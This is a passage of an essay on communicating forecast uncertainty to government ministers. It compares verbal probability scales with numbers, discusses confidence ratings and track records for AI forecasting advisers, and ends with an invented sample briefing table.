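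Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, tested whether verbal probabilities add anything when numbers are also given. The 1,202 Canadian and American participants read an invented forecast about whether half of a group of 1,000 displaced civilians would survive. The table covers participants who had first seen NATO's scale with its numerical ranges.

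| How the forecast gave the probability | Best guess inside NATO's range | Answered about 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase only | 40% | 37% |
| Phrase and range | 69% | 9% |
| Range only | 69% | 6% |

When readers saw only phrases, their median estimate for both "likely" and "unlikely" was about 50%. Some of these readers may have used 50% to mean that they did not know. Excluding them improved the results for phrases, but numbers still did better. Three in ten readers who had the range printed in front of them still gave a best guess outside it, so carelessness probably explains some of the disagreement in all three groups.

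The participants were members of the public answering an online survey, and officials who read intelligence every week might do better. But in Stastny and Lehner's study, experienced analysts who read American intelligence reports also disagreed widely about what the same report implied.

Agencies could instead choose probability ranges that match how people already use phrases such as "realistic possibility". Ho, Budescu and colleagues built scales this way in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (2015), and readers understood them better than the official American and British ones. The UK government says this research informed its own phrases and ranges. But in an online quiz with more than 150,000 judgements, described in Kucharski's *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, readers disagreed more about the meaning of "realistic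 possibility" than about any other phrase.

Dhami and Mandel (2021) reviewed the research in *Words or numbers?* and concluded that the benefits of stating probabilities as numbers outweigh the drawbacks. Numbers are harder for analysts to produce, and readers who are weak at arithmetic may misunderstand them. Training and practice can reduce both problems, but they cannot remove the vagueness of words. The case for numbers is stronger with an AI forecaster, because turning its number into a phrase would take extra work.

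### What rounding costs

Turning forecasts into phrases also throws away information. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) rounded 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament to match common verbal scales, including those that intelligence agencies recommend. The rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate. Barbara Mellers, one of the researchers, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, which works on early warning of mass atrocities, that rounding discards the beliefs of the most accurate and thoughtful forecasters.

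A rough calculation suggests that using the American scale's terms instead of numbers adds about 0.003 to the Brier score on average. It assumes that a well-calibrated forecaster's probabilities are spread evenly between 1% and 99%, and that a reader who knows the scale takes the midpoint of each term's range. A range of width w then adds w² / 12 on average, which is about 0.005 for the 25-point range for "likely" and about 0.001 for the 10-point range for "roughly even chance".

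That loss is about as large as the better-informed forecasters' edge over the market in the Foresight Arena simulation. A department could pay for a better adviser and lose most of the improvement by reporting the adviser's forecasts in phrases instead of numbers.

Another of the researchers, Jeffrey Friedman, told the museum that precision brought especially large gains for rare events. On the American scale, "almost no chance" covers both 1% and 5%. A £3 million precaution against a £100 million loss is worth buying at 5%, when the expected loss is £5 million, but not at 1%, when it is £1 million.

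A former US analyst complained in The Cipher Brief that few reports used the American scale. He wants fewer, broader categories because he thinks the present ones make analysts draw needlessly fine distinctions. Broader categories might persuade more analysts to use the scale, but the tournament data suggest that readers would get less accurate estimates. Friedman's earlier experiment with officials suggests that precision helps only forecasters with the skill to use it, and an AI adviser's record can show whether it has that skill.

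A department doesn't need to report every digit. Rounding forecasts to the nearest 5%, so that 37.4% becomes 35%, adds only about 0.0002 to the Brier score on average. Forecasts below 10% or above 90% need finer steps, and for those below 1%, a figure such as "1 in 500" is probably easier to read.

### Probability and confidence

Two forecasts of 50% can rest on different amounts of evidence. A forecast for the toss of a fair coin will stay at 50% until the coin lands, but a forecast for an election with no opinion polls yet may move to 80% after one good poll.

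Agencies describe this difference with a separate rating. British analysts rate their confidence in a judgement as high, moderate or low, based on the information behind it, how rigorously they analysed it, and how complex and changeable the subject is. The UK government says analysts can also use the rating to explain how easily the judgement might change.

Readers often confuse likelihood with confidence. In a 2019 paper, released in 2024, the National Intelligence University describes senior American officials who were puzzled by assessments that put both in the same sentence. In 2013 the official in charge of integrating the agencies' work told the agencies to separate the two in the President's Daily Brief and some other reports. The 2015 version of Directive 203 extended the rule, forbidding analysts to combine a confidence level, such as "high confidence", with a degree of likelihood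 in one sentence.

Confusion between probability and confidence continued, partly because the same evidence affects both. The university's researchers give the example of an analyst who writes that Sylvania "almost certainly" will invade Freedonia tomorrow, and then that confidence in this judgement is low. This makes no sense, because nobody should be almost certain on weak evidence. An official who sees an AI forecast of 95% based on two news articles should ask whether those articles justify that much certainty.

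One sentence can state both clearly if it replaces the confidence label with the reason for doubt and its likely effect:

> We put the chance of a coup by 31 March at 30%, but we rely mostly on press reports, and the army's pay talks next week could move the figure to about 10% or 50%.

This avoids the combination that the American rule forbids, and it helps a minister decide whether to wait. Suppose the forecast of a coup is 30%, and a precaution costing £25 million would prevent a £100 million loss, so it is worth taking above 25%. Suppose also that the pay talks are equally likely to move the forecast to 10% or to 50%, and that the coup cannot happen before they end. If the forecast rises to 50%, the minister spends the £25 million. If it falls to 10%, the minister does nothing, which costs £10 million on average. Waiting therefore costs £17.5 million on average, £7.5 million less than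 acting now. If no news were due that could move the forecast, waiting would save nothing.

Repeated runs of an AI forecaster cannot show on their own how strong the evidence behind a probability is. If ten runs all give estimates between 28% and 32%, the system is consistent, but all ten may rely on the same thin reports.

### What senior British officials wanted from AI

The best evidence on how senior officials receive AI-based intelligence comes from *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), a study by the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security. Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation and its signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, commissioned it. The researchers interviewed or held focus groups with 30 people, including analysts and assessment staff. They also ran a tabletop exercise in which 16 senior officials had to respond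 to a threat to an election, using invented results from an AI classifier.

The officials trusted AI more to spot events than to explain what had caused them. They considered its findings a good reason to investigate, but not enough on their own to justify high-stakes action, and they wanted ordinary intelligence to support them. They questioned AI results much more closely than intelligence from other sources, and all of them were uncomfortable with systems whose reasoning nobody could follow.

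They wanted different amounts of detail. A few asked how the system had performed in the past, how its makers had tested it and what data they had trained it on. These people dominated the discussion, and others dropped out of parts of it. One said, "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision."

Hughes and colleagues propose reporting in layers. The assessment should make sense to someone with no technical knowledge, and an annex should give the system's performance and limits to anyone who asks. Analysts would reduce the technical measures to two, the model's accuracy and its past consistency, and then to a single rating of "statistical confidence", which would help them choose a phrase from the Yardstick and a confidence rating. The researchers also recommend training, short optional briefings before major decisions, and formal accreditation of AI systems.

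Presenting information in layers is sensible, but reducing a forecast to a final phrase, as proposed, goes too far. Two systems could earn the same rating, one after 900 past cases and the other after 20, and a minister who saw only the phrase could not tell them apart. The more technical officials asked for the system's past performance, among other things, and it can be explained in one plain sentence, so it belongs on the front page.

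The exercise was small, and it ended in January 2024, when AI forecasters were far weaker than they are now. The officials knew that researchers were watching them, which may have made them more careful. They were also judging a system that sorts material, and they might respond differently to one that gives probabilities and has a public track record. Hughes and colleagues expect officials to ask for less assurance as AI becomes familiar, which would be dangerous if familiarity grew faster than the evidence.

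Their first recommendation was that the head of Britain's intelligence assessment profession should write guidance on uncertainty in AI-based intelligence, including standard terms for its limits. The UK government's document on the Yardstick came out eleven months later and does not mention AI. No public guidance on the subject appears to have followed. In the meantime, analysts could easily adopt James Ancell's advice, in the Government Analysis Function blog, to routinely say when and how they used AI.

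### Bodies that publish their errors

Economic forecasters have more practice than intelligence agencies at reporting their own mistakes. The Office for Budget Responsibility, which produces the British government's official economic and fiscal forecasts, must by law assess the accuracy of its past forecasts at least once a year, and it publishes the results in its Forecast Evaluation Reports. Because its forecasts assume that the government's current policies will continue, the reports can separate errors caused by later policy changes from errors in the forecasting itself. A department could do something similar for an AI adviser by separately listing the forecasts that the department's own actions may have affected.

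The fixed timetable is just as useful. The office reports after both good and bad years, so readers can see its record without waiting for a scandal.

After inflation rose far above its forecasts, the Bank of England asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review how it forecasts. In his review, published in April 2024, he recommended dropping the Bank's fan charts, which use bands of shading to show how far inflation might stray from the central forecast. He thought the charts conveyed little that the Bank could not say more directly, and he wanted it to publish alternative scenarios. The Bank has since made more use of scenarios in its reports. Ministers, too, are more likely to use a sentence about what could change a forecast than a chart of its margin of error.

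### Objections to numbers

When the Defense Intelligence Agency tried putting percentages in its reports in 1976, with letters from A to C for confidence in the sources, it met the objection that percentages look too scientific. The agency asked 750 readers for their views, and most of the 128 who replied liked the percentages, but few liked the letters (Marchio 2014, *If the Weatherman Can*). The agency dropped the letters and kept the percentages until at least August 1977.

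The trial of percentages seems to have faded mainly because the officials who had pushed for it left. Other readers had never cared much, and a 1977 study based on 97 interviews found them content with words like "probably". One analyst also blamed the agency's failure to track whether the percentages were accurate, which left readers unable to tell a careful 70% from a guess. Several analysts also warned that readers would see more precision than the evidence justified.

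Imprecise evidence is a better reason to explain what could change a forecast than to replace its numbers with words, since the official scales turn the words back into numbers anyway. *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* suggests dropping the phrases and giving only a range, which could then show the analyst's own uncertainty. A forecaster who writes "20–35%" expresses their own uncertainty, whereas "unlikely (20–45%)" only repeats the official table.

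A more serious worry is that officials will use numbers as cover. A minister who wants to do nothing can point to a forecast of 24% when the threshold is 25%, and blame the machine if the event happens. But words provide cover too. Thaler, Toma and Wang (2024), in *Numbers Tell, Words Sell*, found that people who want to persuade choose vague language strategically. In one of their experiments, academic researchers described effect sizes from economics papers to government policymakers. Friedman and colleagues mention General Gray, who helped plan the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. Sixteen years later he still regretted not insisting on figures, because he believed that people had misunderstood the word "fair" in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's assessment.

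The best way to keep a forecast from being used as political cover is to have ministers set their threshold for acting before they see it, and to print that threshold next to the probability. A minister can still overrule the forecast or change the threshold, but has to do it openly. The department should also decide in advance which past questions count as similar when it reports an adviser's track record, or someone will pick the ones that make the adviser look good.

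Forecasters fear blame for a single miss. If an adviser says 30% and the event happens, a newspaper will report that the adviser was wrong, however well calibrated it is. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that when a forecaster had given an event a low probability and it happened anyway, numbers hurt the forecaster's credibility less than words did. When the event did not happen, words were better for credibility. For high probabilities, the format made no difference. Since most unlikely events do not happen, a forecaster who uses numbers may usually look slightly less credible than one who uses words, but more credible when an unlikely event does happen.

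The same experiments suggest another reason to prefer numbers. Words conveyed implied advice more clearly than probability, and numbers did the opposite. A minister who reads that a coup is "unlikely" may take it as advice to do nothing, even when the chance is 30% and the minister would want to act at 25%.

### A half-page for a minister

The example below is invented. It gives the track record as counts because Vivalt and Coville's experiment suggests that counts are easier to use than a margin of error. Brier scores, the model's version and the full list of past questions would go in an annex.

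| | Chance of a coup in Country X by 31 March |
|---|---|
| Forecast | The AI adviser puts the chance at 30%. Our analysts, who gave their figure before seeing the adviser's, put it at 20%. |
| Your threshold | In October you decided to send embassy families home at 25% and to close the embassy at 50%. The two forecasts fall on either side of 25%. |
| What could change the forecast | Both forecasts rely mostly on press reports that soldiers have not received their pay. Talks end on 14 January. The adviser's figure would fall to about 10% if they succeed and rise to about 50% if they fail. |
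| Record on similar questions | This version of the adviser has forecast 120 times whether a government would fall within three months. In 40 cases it gave a chance between 20% and 40%, with an average of 29%. The government fell in 11 of those 40 cases (28%). Across all 120 cases, 20 governments fell. |
| Limits of that record | Forty cases are few. The true rate for forecasts like this one could be anywhere from about 16% to 43%. When the adviser and our analysts differed by 10 points or more, the adviser was closer 14 times out of 25, which could be luck. |
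| Where the adviser has no record | Only 4 of the 120 questions were about coups. We have no scores for its forecasts of what would follow if the pay talks succeed or fail, or if we send families home. It has not seen our secret reports. |
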